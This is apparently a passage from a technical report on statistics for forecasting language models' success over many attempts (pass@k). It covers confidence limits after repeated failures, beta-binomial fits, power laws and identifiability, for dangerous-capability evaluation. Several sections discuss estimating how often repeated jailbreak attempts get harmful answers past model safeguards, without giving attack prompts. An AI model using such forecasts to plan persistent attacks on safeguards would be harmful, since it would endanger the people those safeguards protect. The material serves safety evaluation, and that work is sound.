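The evaluator can still put an upper limit on what the task's success probability might be. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest value that the failures don't rule out at 95% confidence:

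$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 failures this is 0.99%, close to the rule of thumb 3/n. Putting it into the formula for K attempts gives the highest chance of success that the record allows an attacker:

$$1-(1-p_{\max})^K = 1-0.05^{K/n}$$

| Failures, with no success | K = 30 | K = 300 | K = 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 78% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | >99.9% |
| 3,000 | 3.0% | 26% | 63% |
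| 60,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

After 300 failures, an attacker with 30 attempts has at most a 26% chance of success, but the upper limit for an attacker with 1,000 attempts is close to 100%. The true chance may be far lower in either case, but an evaluator can't establish that from the failures alone.

To rule out more than a 5% chance of success within K attempts, the evaluator needs about 58 times K failures, since the logarithm of 0.05 is about 58 times the logarithm of 0.95. For K = 1,000, that is about 58,400 attempts. At the $10 per attempt that AISI and Irregular reported, the evaluator would spend about $584,000 on one task to rule out an attack that costs $10,000. For any large budget, proving a task safe through repeated failures is impractical.

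The limit also assumes that every failure is informative. If 200 of the 300 attempts were refusals, only 100 tested the model's ability, and the 26% rises to 59%. If the scorer misses half of all true successes, the 26% rises to about 45%. If the attempts ran in ten batches, each on a machine whose faults could have made the whole batch fail, the 300 failures may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts.

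Evaluators shouldn't combine failures from different tasks as if they came from one. Thirty failures on each of ten tasks show that the average success probability is below about 1%, but the probability on a single task could still be 9.5%. Testing more tasks also makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. For 95% confidence that the limits for 100 tasks are all correct, 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.0005, and the 26% limit rises to 53%.

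### Bayesian estimates after no successes

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability of success, which is easier to use in a decision than an upper limit. After a long run of failures, though, that probability depends heavily on the prior.

A flat prior treats every value of p as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. For results that are either success or failure, it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), as *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) notes. The statistician Harold Jeffreys also proposed a different prior, described in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020), which puts a lump of probability at exactly 0 and another at exactly 1. The lump at 0 represents a model that can never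 do the task. The table shows what each prior implies after 300 failures, where the third prior starts with a quarter of its probability in each lump.

| Method, after 300 failures | K = 30 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact 95% upper limit | 26% | >99.9% |
| 95% upper limit, flat prior | 26% | >99.9% |
| 95% upper limit, Jeffreys Beta prior | 17% | 99.8% |
| Probability of success, flat prior | 9% | 77% |
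| Probability of success, Jeffreys Beta prior | 5% | 52% |
| Probability of success, prior with lumps | 0.06% | 0.5% |

At K = 1,000, the probability of success ranges from 0.5% to 77%, although every row uses the same 300 failures. The lowest figure comes from a prior that gives the task a good chance of being impossible. That prior is hard to justify for a language model, which gives nearly every text some small probability. The exact limit needs no prior, so it is the better choice for a claim that a model is unlikely to succeed.

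The Jeffreys Beta prior is still useful when an evaluator has to average over many tasks without treating the unsolved ones as impossible. It replaces the success rate c/n with (c + ½)/(n + 1), so 300 failures give an estimate of about 0.17% instead of zero. The choice can matter even after thousands of attempts per task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* examines data on 140 programming problems, 87 of which a model failed to solve in 10,000 attempts each. The estimated share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 71.3% using the raw success rates and 67.8% using the Jeffreys adjustment.

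## Extrapolating success on a fixed list of tasks

When k is larger than the number of recorded attempts per task, the unbiased estimator no longer works and the evaluator has to forecast pass@k. Raw success rates are a poor substitute because using them means assuming that every unsolved task is impossible, and most tasks in a hard set may be unsolved.

Researchers have tried two better approaches. One is to fit a curve to pass@k over the measured range and extend it. The other is to estimate the difficulty distribution (how success probabilities are spread over the tasks) and calculate pass@k from that.

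### Extending the curve

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of 128 to 140 mathematics and programming problems. They also sampled 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Much of the later work on forecasting relies on their published data.

Repeated sampling raised the share of competitive programming problems that a 2-billion-parameter model solved from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, another model solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, at a time when the best system solved 43% with one. But none of the eight models in the older Pythia family solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

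For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues found that two constants, a and b, were enough to describe the curve:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp\left(-a\,k^{-b}\right)$$

−log(pass@k) therefore follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, and it forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for models writing formal mathematical proofs. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula to all the data, up to 10,000 attempts. A close fit therefore shows that the formula can describe a finished curve, which is easier than predicting the later part from the earlier part.

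Brown and colleagues also found a pattern that might help with forecasting. Within a family of models, the curves had nearly the same shape on a logarithmic scale and were mainly shifted along the axis that counts attempts. For example, to go from 20% to 40% of problems solved, a weak model would need to multiply its attempts by about the same factor as a strong one. An evaluator might be able to use the shape of the curve from a smaller, cheaper model in the same family as the one under test, but Brown and colleagues only compared finished curves and didn't try this.

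Their data also show how faulty tasks distort the curve at large k. On a set of school mathematics problems, their largest model solved all but one within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. In the programming set, they ran known correct solutions to 122 problems, and the tests for 35 of those problems rejected at least one correct solution. The few tasks still unsolved at large k determine the shape of the curve, so a few faulty tasks matter far more there than at k = 1.

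### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising because the chance that any single task remains unsolved falls much faster. If p is 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.003% after 100. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on real records that failure fell exponentially on each task, while the average over tasks usually followed a power law. They traced the difference to how difficulty is distributed across tasks.

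Let f(p) be the density of tasks with success probability p. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all of them:

$$U(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

When k is large, tasks with p well above 1/k contribute almost nothing. A task with p = 10/k, for example, has less than a 0.005% chance of remaining unsolved. So only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that it is roughly C·pᵇ⁻¹ there, for some positive constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, and substituting u = kp gives

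$$U(k)\approx C\int_0^\infty p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The last integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k. When U(k) is small, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to U(k), which gives Brown's formula with a = CΓ(b).

The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those whose success probability per attempt, p, is below 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse under mild conditions, showing that if the average follows a power law at large k, the difficulty distribution must have a power-law shape near zero.

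The exponent b describes how concentrated the tasks are near a success probability of 0, with a smaller b meaning more concentration. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of unsolved tasks to a tenth. If b is 0.3, the same increase in attempts only halves the number.

One of the records, from tests in which researchers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers past models' safeguards, had no such tail. Every request in the set succeeded on Llama 3 8B within the sampling budget, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. The same happens with any finite list of tasks if none is impossible. Once the number of attempts k is far beyond 1/p, where p is the chance of success per attempt on the hardest task, the average failure rate falls exponentially. If some tasks are impossible, the curve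 levels off below 100% instead. A power law can therefore describe only the middle of the curve for a real task list.

The exponent also depends on the choice of tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a range of difficulty. An evaluator who replaces half the tasks should estimate the exponent again, even if the model hasn't changed.

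### Problems with fitting a line

Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual way of estimating the exponent, which is to calculate pass@k for many values of k and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Ordinary regression assumes the points on the line are independent measurements, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. Calculating a hundred points from the same attempts therefore makes the line look much better supported than it is.

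The points also differ greatly in precision. For a task with a 1% success probability and 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 percentage points at k = 100. Ordinary regression weights both equally, even though the evaluator wants to extrapolate from the noisy end of the line.

A third problem remains even with perfect data. There may be a second power law that is too faint to notice at small k. Suppose the unsolved share is

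$$U(k)=0.9\,k^{-0.5}+0.05\,k^{-0.05}$$

where the second term comes from a small group of much harder tasks. The unsolved share is 95% after one attempt and 33% after ten. A straight line through those two points predicts that 1.4% of tasks will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4.1%, almost three times as many.

Kazdan and colleagues report that regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before measuring its error. Such predictions are possible because the line they describe is fitted to log(pass@k). Brown's formula instead uses a straight line for log(−log(pass@k)), so its predictions can't exceed 100%. The criticisms of the points apply to both versions, but the measured errors are weaker evidence against Brown's.

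### Fitting the difficulty distribution

The usual choice for the difficulty distribution is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α is the exponent b in the power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted distributions of this general kind by calculating each task's raw success rate and sorting the rates into bins, with a bottom bin for tasks too hard to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth that of a fitted line. Fitting a line took roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning skews the fitted distribution and that the method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

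They fit the counts directly instead. If a task's p comes from a beta distribution and the model makes n attempts, the probability of exactly c successes is

$$\Pr(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the tasks and has a computer find the α and β that make the product largest. A task with no successes in 1,000 attempts then counts as stronger evidence of difficulty than one with none in ten, although both have a raw rate of zero.

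Pass@k follows from α and β without any simulation. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give it as a product:

$$1-\text{pass@}k=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt at a task fails after i failed attempts. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the first attempt fails 3/3.3 = 91% of the time. After nine failures, the next attempt fails 12/12.3 = 98% of the time, because the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hard ones.

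The table compares the true pass@k for this distribution, Beta(0.3, 3), with three forecasts. The first uses raw success rates from ten attempts per task. The other two fit a curve through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10, one using Brown's formula and the other using a straight line for log(pass@k).

| k | True pass@k | Raw success rates | Brown's formula | Line for log(pass@k) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
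| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 31% | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 67% | 37% | 67% | 153% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 37% | 85% | 630% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 37% | 93% | over 2,000% |

The raw success rates never predict that more than 37% of tasks will be solved, because the other 63% had no success in ten attempts. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at each of those remaining tasks would solve 73% of them. Brown's formula does well here, but this test is easy because it uses exact values and a single power law.

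In the example, about 19% of the tasks have a success probability below 1 in 1,000, and about 17% remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Each further tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share, as the derivation implies for an exponent of 0.3.

### Giving hard tasks more attempts

Attempts on easy tasks provide little information about pass@k at large k. Whether the model's success rate per attempt is 25% or 75%, it will almost certainly solve the task within 1,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Once a task has one success, the remaining attempts go to the tasks that still have none.

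They support the rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator, the one that uses raw success rates. If the evaluator somehow knew every p, the number of attempts that minimises the variance would be proportional to

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

This is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a task with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with a 1 in 200 chance. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture that the same idea applies to their own method.

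Choosing attempts this way would bias the direct estimator, but it doesn't bias the fit in the same way. The choice of task depends only on earlier results, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't contain α or β. The same values of α and β therefore still maximise the likelihood.

The rule helps most when a few tasks are much harder than the rest. Kazdan and colleagues found that it made little or no difference when most tasks were hard, since there were few easy tasks to take attempts from. They also had trouble isolating its benefit on real data. Dangerous-capability tests often consist mainly of tasks that the model usually fails, so the rule will probably help little there. It may still be worth using, because it roughly matched or beat equal allocation in every synthetic case they tried.

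### How accurate the forecasts have been

Kazdan and colleagues tested their full method on Brown's data and on records of attempts to get past safeguards, with 10,000 attempts per task to check the forecasts against. They forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from budgets averaging between one and 100 attempts per task. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from regression or binning for nearly every budget and k, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

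Their most precise published figures come from a synthetic test with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors gives the typical error at k = 1,000. For the beta-binomial fit, this was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with extra attempts on hard tasks, against 17 and 5 points for the binning method. The test favours the beta-binomial fit, though, because the success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Success probabilities on real tasks may not follow a beta distribution.

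Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide a larger test on real data. They wanted to estimate how often a model's safeguards fail when someone tries many times. Their method, SABER, also fits a beta-binomial distribution, but it offers two ways to forecast from it. The first uses both fitted parameters. The second, called the anchored version, starts from the measured pass@n and uses only α to extend it to K attempts:

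$$\widehat{\text{pass@}K}=1-(1-\text{pass@}n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, pass@10 is 37%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.627 × 0.01^0.3, or 84%. The true value is 83%. The forecast depends heavily on α. It would be 75% if α were 0.2 and 90% if α were 0.4.

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and automatic judge on 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored version forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points using raw success rates. Measuring the rate directly would take 159,000 attempts for each combination, ten times as many as the forecast needed.

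The forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, too high in two and exact in one, where the rate had already reached 100%. The largest error was also an underestimate, 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%. These errors are small, but an evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a model should add a margin. All 12 true rates were between 72% and 100%, so the test provides little evidence about tasks where even 1,000 attempts rarely succeed.

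Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can change with k. On one model, an attack method that had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

Tironi and colleagues tested a more flexible version that mixes up to four beta distributions, using a statistical criterion to choose how many. In 95% of cases, the choice was a single beta. They used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. The table gives their average error in forecasting pass@60, in percentage points, for competition mathematics benchmarks of 30 tasks each and for a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions.

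| Attempts per task | Mathematics, raw rates | Mathematics, beta fit | Graduate questions, raw rates | Graduate questions, beta fit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The beta fit did much better with 3,600 tasks than with 30, probably in large part because each task is one draw from the difficulty distribution, though the models and difficulties also differed. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect within one dataset, where cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9. In a simulation with 159 tasks, they also found that 50 attempts per task estimated α and β almost as well as 1,000 did. An evaluator with 50 attempts on each task should therefore spend any extra money on more tasks if the beta shape is right, but on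 more attempts per task if it is wrong, because those show more of the hard end of the distribution.

Both groups also give confidence intervals. With 30 tasks and five attempts on each, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals for pass@60 averaged 25 points wide, and all 20 contained the value measured from 80 attempts. The intervals allow for chance in which tasks were chosen, but the check used the same 30 tasks, so they should contain the measured value more than 95% of the time. This makes the result weaker evidence that the intervals are reliable. SABER's interval for the anchored forecast allows only for error in α and treats the measured pass@n as exact, so it is likely to be too narrow when there are few tasks. Neither kind of interval allows for the difficulty distribution having a different shape than the one assumed.

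### Tasks that may be impossible

A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so its pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. But a model will never solve a broken task, or one that needs more time than the setup allows. Kazdan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half the tasks have a 30% success probability and the other half have none. The true pass@k approaches 50%, but with too few attempts on the impossible half, the fit can't separate impossible tasks from hard ones and the forecast is too high.

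One remedy is zero inflation, which adds a third parameter for the share of tasks the model can never solve. If that share is z, the forecast becomes (1 − z) times the pass@k of the remaining tasks. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared statistical models of this general kind on three sets of programming problems and found zero inflation particularly informative where many tasks had success probabilities close to zero.

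Their approach is empirical Bayes, in which the evaluator estimates the prior from the other tasks in the set instead of choosing it beforehand. This can change the forecast considerably. After ten failures on one task, a flat prior gives a 99% chance of at least one success in the next 990 attempts. If the other tasks suggest that very low success probabilities are common in the set, and the estimated prior is Beta(0.3, 3), the chance is 73%.

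Zero inflation is risky in a safety evaluation because it can count very hard tasks as impossible and so lower the forecast. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, 17% of tasks are unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but half of those would be solved by the 10,000th. Before assuming that some tasks are impossible, an evaluator should look for the fault or limit that makes them so. If none is found, it is safer to fit the model with and without zero inflation and report both forecasts.

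### Choosing a method

If the evaluator has made at least k attempts at every task, the unbiased estimator is the best choice. It had the lowest error in all nine comparisons that Tironi and colleagues made at such values of k.

For larger k, the beta-binomial fit is a sensible default. The anchored version usually does better when every task had the same number of attempts. When the number of attempts varied between tasks, Feng and colleagues found that using both fitted parameters was more accurate for short forecasts and about equally accurate for longer ones. Its error was 0.8 points lower when forecasting from an average of 50 attempts to 200. A mixture of several beta distributions is worth trying only with many tasks and many attempts, since the counts from five attempts per task can't determine more than two components.

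Brown's formula is a useful cross-check when there are hundreds of attempts per task. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that fitted power laws may work better for developers, who can run far more attempts than Kazdan's team could. If the two methods disagree, there is probably too little data on the hardest tasks to support either forecast. Beyond the measured range, raw success rates are useful mainly as a likely lower bound on the true pass@k.

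The evaluator can test the chosen method on the attempts already recorded. If there are 100 per task, they can fit the method to the first ten and forecast pass@100, which the full record measures directly. A large error is a good reason not to trust the method's forecast of pass@1,000, but a small error is weaker evidence in its favor, because the longer forecast depends on harder tasks about which the first 100 attempts reveal little. Researchers have proved that this limits every forecast of this kind.

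None of the tests on real data had more than 10,000 attempts per task to check against, so they could hardly distinguish a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success from an impossible one. If an evaluator tries a task a dozen times and an attacker can make 50,000 attempts, predicting the attacker's success requires extrapolating about 4,000-fold. Feng and colleagues' main result covers a tenfold extrapolation, and Tironi and colleagues' longest is 16-fold.

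## What the counts can determine beyond the sampled budget

All of these forecasts depend on an assumed shape for the difficulty distribution, usually a beta. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Pranav Singh and Prashant Singh prove that success counts generally can't determine this shape, even with infinitely many tasks. If every task gets n attempts, the counts don't determine pass@k for any k above n.

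### Two sets of tasks with the same counts

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each task and succeeds 20% of the time. If every task has a 20% success probability, ten attempts at each would solve 89% of them. If the model always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts would still solve only that 20%. With one attempt per task, even a million tasks wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases.

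A second attempt at each task can distinguish the two cases. The model would succeed twice on 4% of the tasks in the first case and on 20% in the second. Liu (2026) makes the same comparison in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* for systems that take a majority vote over several answers. But other pairs of difficulty distributions still produce the same success rates after two attempts.

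For example, suppose a model makes two attempts at each of 350 tasks. It succeeds twice on 35 tasks, once on 70 and never on 245. Either of these sets would produce those counts on average:

- 210 tasks are impossible and 140 have a success probability of 1/2.
- 30 tasks are certain successes and 320 have a success probability of 1/8.

The table shows pass@k for both sets, and for a beta distribution that also produces the same counts.

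| k | 210 impossible, 140 at 1/2 | Beta(1/3, 4/3) | 30 certain, 320 at 1/8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 55% | 76% |
| 100 | 40% | 78% | >99.9% |

For any k above 2, every difficulty distribution that produces these counts has a pass@k between the values in the two outer columns. This range is the identified interval, and every value in it fits the data equally well unless the evaluator assumes a shape for the distribution. A beta-binomial fit would give a pass@100 of 78%, but the counts are equally consistent with any value from 40% to nearly 100%.

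### Why more tasks don't help

The chance of two successes in two attempts at a task is p², the chance of exactly one is 2p − 2p², and the chance of none is 1 − 2p + p². Averaged over the tasks, these probabilities depend only on the averages of p and p², the first two moments of the difficulty distribution. Both sets above have an average p of 0.2 and an average p² of 0.1, so they produce the same counts.

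If mⱼ is the average of pʲ across tasks, the expected share of tasks unsolved after three attempts is 1 − 3m₁ + 3m₂ − m₃. The third moment m₃ is 0.05 for the set with impossible tasks and 0.0875 for the other, so their pass@3 differs. With only two attempts per task, m₃ cannot be measured directly.

The same holds for any n. The counts from n attempts determine the first n moments and nothing more, while the unsolved share after k attempts depends on the first k:

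$$U(k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}(-1)^j\binom{k}{j}m_j$$

The counts supply every moment in the sum as long as k is no larger than n. When k is larger, some moments are missing, but the known ones restrict what they can be, so the answer is an interval. Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of the share of tasks with no successes, one success and so on, but it can't distinguish between distributions that predict exactly the same shares.

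The interval tends to widen quickly as k moves away from n. Liu found the same pattern for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If a model is right half the time and the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.1, data from two answers per question narrow the accuracy of a three-answer vote to a range 4.5 percentage points wide, but leave a range of 90 points for a vote over unlimited answers.

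Other fields encountered this problem earlier. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, asked how well one could estimate the distribution of individual flu risks from records of whether each of a million people had the flu in each of five years. They proved that, in the worst case, the average distance between the estimated and true distributions stays above 1/(4n), where n is the number of observations per person, however many people there are. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, studied discrimination using experiments in which other researchers had sent fictitious résumés to employers. The number of résumés sent to each job determines which moments of the callback rates can be recovered from the data.

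Tian's limit is only 0.025 for ten attempts per task, but this kind of distance is a poor guide to pass@k. Lowering the success probability of half the tasks from 0.001 to zero moves the distribution by 0.0005 but lowers pass@1,000 by 32 percentage points.

More flexible fitting software doesn't solve the problem either. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) studied a fit that allows a distribution of any shape in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. It achieves the best possible error rate up to a constant factor, but many different distributions can fit the counts equally well. The software returns only one of them, so an evaluator could easily assume that the data had ruled out the others.

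Confidence intervals from a beta fit can also mislead, because a narrow interval means only that the data determine which beta distribution fits best, and the true distribution may not be a beta. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate animal populations from repeated trapping, since some animals are harder to catch than others. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict almost identical trapping records from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) added that the data may determine the population size if one family of distributions is assumed, but not without that assumption.

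The counts also can't determine the power-law exponent. Singh and Singh construct two difficulty distributions that produce identical counts from 64 attempts per task. One has success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its failure rate follows a power law. The other has only a finite number of success probabilities, so its failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

### How wide the interval is on real data

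To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true success probability and worked out what counts an unlimited supply of such problems would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that fit those counts.

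The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and CodeContests of competitive programming problems.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000, from the full data | Range with n = 16 | Range with n = 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, 8B | 6.73% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.63–6.83% |
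| MATH, 70B | 3.14% | 0.003–7.55% | 3.08–3.19% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.214% | 0.214–0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate for the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH is about 2,600 times the lowest possible rate. With 64 attempts, the two rates differ by less than 4%.

The CodeContests result is probably the most relevant to a safety evaluator, though, because the model fails most of the problems, as models often do in dangerous-capability tests. With 16 attempts per problem, pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%. This is the widest interval in the table in percentage points, although the ratio between the failure rates at its ends, about 1.5, is the smallest.

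For CodeContests, the apparent precision at n = 64 depends on treating the 87 problems with no successes in 10,000 attempts as impossible. The ranges also leave out the error from having only 127 to 140 problems. Singh and Singh chose the four cases deliberately, so the cases don't show how often intervals this wide or narrow occur.

Much of the ambiguity comes from tasks that usually produce no success in an evaluator's n attempts but that an attacker with k attempts would usually solve. These tasks have success probabilities between about 1/k and 1/n, or between 0.1% and about 6% for n = 16 and k = 1,000.

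The number of such tasks is only a rough warning sign, because the interval's width also depends on the easy tasks. Singh and Singh checked this with an artificial set of 128 tasks, keeping the success probabilities of the nine hardest fixed and changing those of the other 119. The relative width varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts per task, and by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ with 64. The interval was narrowest when the easy tasks were all about equally difficult, probably because describing them then takes fewer moments, which leaves more to describe the hard ones.

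### The nearly exact case

The counts can sometimes determine the answer almost completely, as they do on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter model solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and all the others more than 20% of the time. A problem with a 20% success probability has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing 64 times in a row, so almost every problem with no successes in 64 attempts must be very hard, like the one solved 13 times.

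If the evaluator had an unlimited supply of problems in the same proportions, 92.0% of the very hard ones would have no successes in 64 attempts, 7.7% would have one and 0.3% would have two. The ratio of problems with one success to problems with none gives the average success probability of the very hard problems. If their probabilities varied much, more of them would have two successes, so the 0.3% share implies that nearly all have similar probabilities. The upper and lower ends of the interval then differ by less than one part in 10⁴⁶.

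An evaluator with the real 127 problems would have only one very hard problem. The model would most likely fail it in all 64 attempts, and the evaluator couldn't tell from those failures whether the success probability was 0.0013 or zero. The near-exact answer therefore describes what the counts could determine with enough problems, and an estimate from a real test of this size would be far less certain.

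The beta-binomial fit did badly on this case even with ideal counts. For this comparison, Singh and Singh used the Jeffreys adjustment instead of raw success rates. The fit predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000, while the 95% interval from the full data was 0.09% to 0.38%. Even the bottom of that interval is more than 85 times the prediction. A beta distribution that fits the 126 easier problems puts almost no probability on an isolated hard one.

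The fit overestimated the model's pass@1,000 by only about 0.2 percentage points. On the other three sets, it underestimated pass@1,000, which is more worrying for a safety evaluation. It predicted that the model would solve 27.7% of the CodeContests problems within 1,000 attempts, while the full data gave 31.9%.

Forecasts with errors of this size can still be useful, especially over shorter ranges. From ten attempts per task, Tironi and colleagues estimated the mean of pass@k over every k from 1 to 60 with an average error of 2.9 points, although ten attempts determine only ten moments. The beta shape was evidently close enough for those benchmarks over an extrapolation of up to sixfold. A different set of tasks or a longer extrapolation would need its own check.

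### Allowing for a limited number of tasks

The identified intervals above require knowing the exact share of tasks that would have each number of successes. Treating the observed shares from 100 tasks as exact doesn't give a valid confidence interval.

*Reasonable uncertainty* (Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh, 2025) shows how serious this mistake can be. Kline and Walters had estimated from an experiment in Mexico City that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. The 74% was the lower end of an identified interval calculated from the observed counts, and it fell to 2% when Gu and colleagues allowed for sampling error. For employers who called back four women and no men, the lower end fell only from 97% to 88%.

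They allowed for sampling error by considering every distribution whose predicted counts were reasonably close to the observed ones, and taking the most extreme answer. Singh and Singh recommend the same approach for pass@k but haven't carried it out. They offer a simpler certificate that uses only the number of tasks with no successes. Let a and b be the ends of an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks that would remain unsolved after n attempts. Then, with at least 95% confidence,

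$$a^{k/n}\le U(k)\le b$$

To see why, let X be the chance that n attempts at a task all fail. The chance that a larger number of attempts, k, all fail is X^(k/n). This can't exceed X, so the average failure rate can't be higher after k attempts than after n, which gives the upper limit. By Jensen's inequality, the average of X^(k/n) is at least the (k/n)th power of the average of X, which gives the lower limit. The two are equal if all the tasks are equally hard.

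For example, if 63 of 100 tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts each, a is about 53% and b about 72%. Pass@20 is then between 28% and 72%, and pass@100 is between 28% and 99.8%, a range too wide to be much use. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, with 16 attempts per problem, the certificate typically put pass@1,000 between 10% and more than 99.99%. The certificate is valid for any difficulty distribution, but at large k it adds little to what the evaluator has already measured.

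### When the counts do settle the answer

Some patterns of counts leave only one possible difficulty distribution. Tian and colleagues give the example of a large number of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land once each way, nearly all the coins must be fair. If their biases varied, more of them would land the same way twice. For tasks with this pattern, pass@k would be 1 − 0.5ᵏ at every k.

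The most important exception in dangerous-capability tests is a model that never succeeds. If it fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the certificate limits pass@100 to 31%. With 1,000 tasks, the limit drops to 3.6%. Adding tasks lowers the limit because it brings the highest plausible average success probability closer to zero. But the limit applies to the average over tasks of the kind tested, so an attacker might still find a much easier one.

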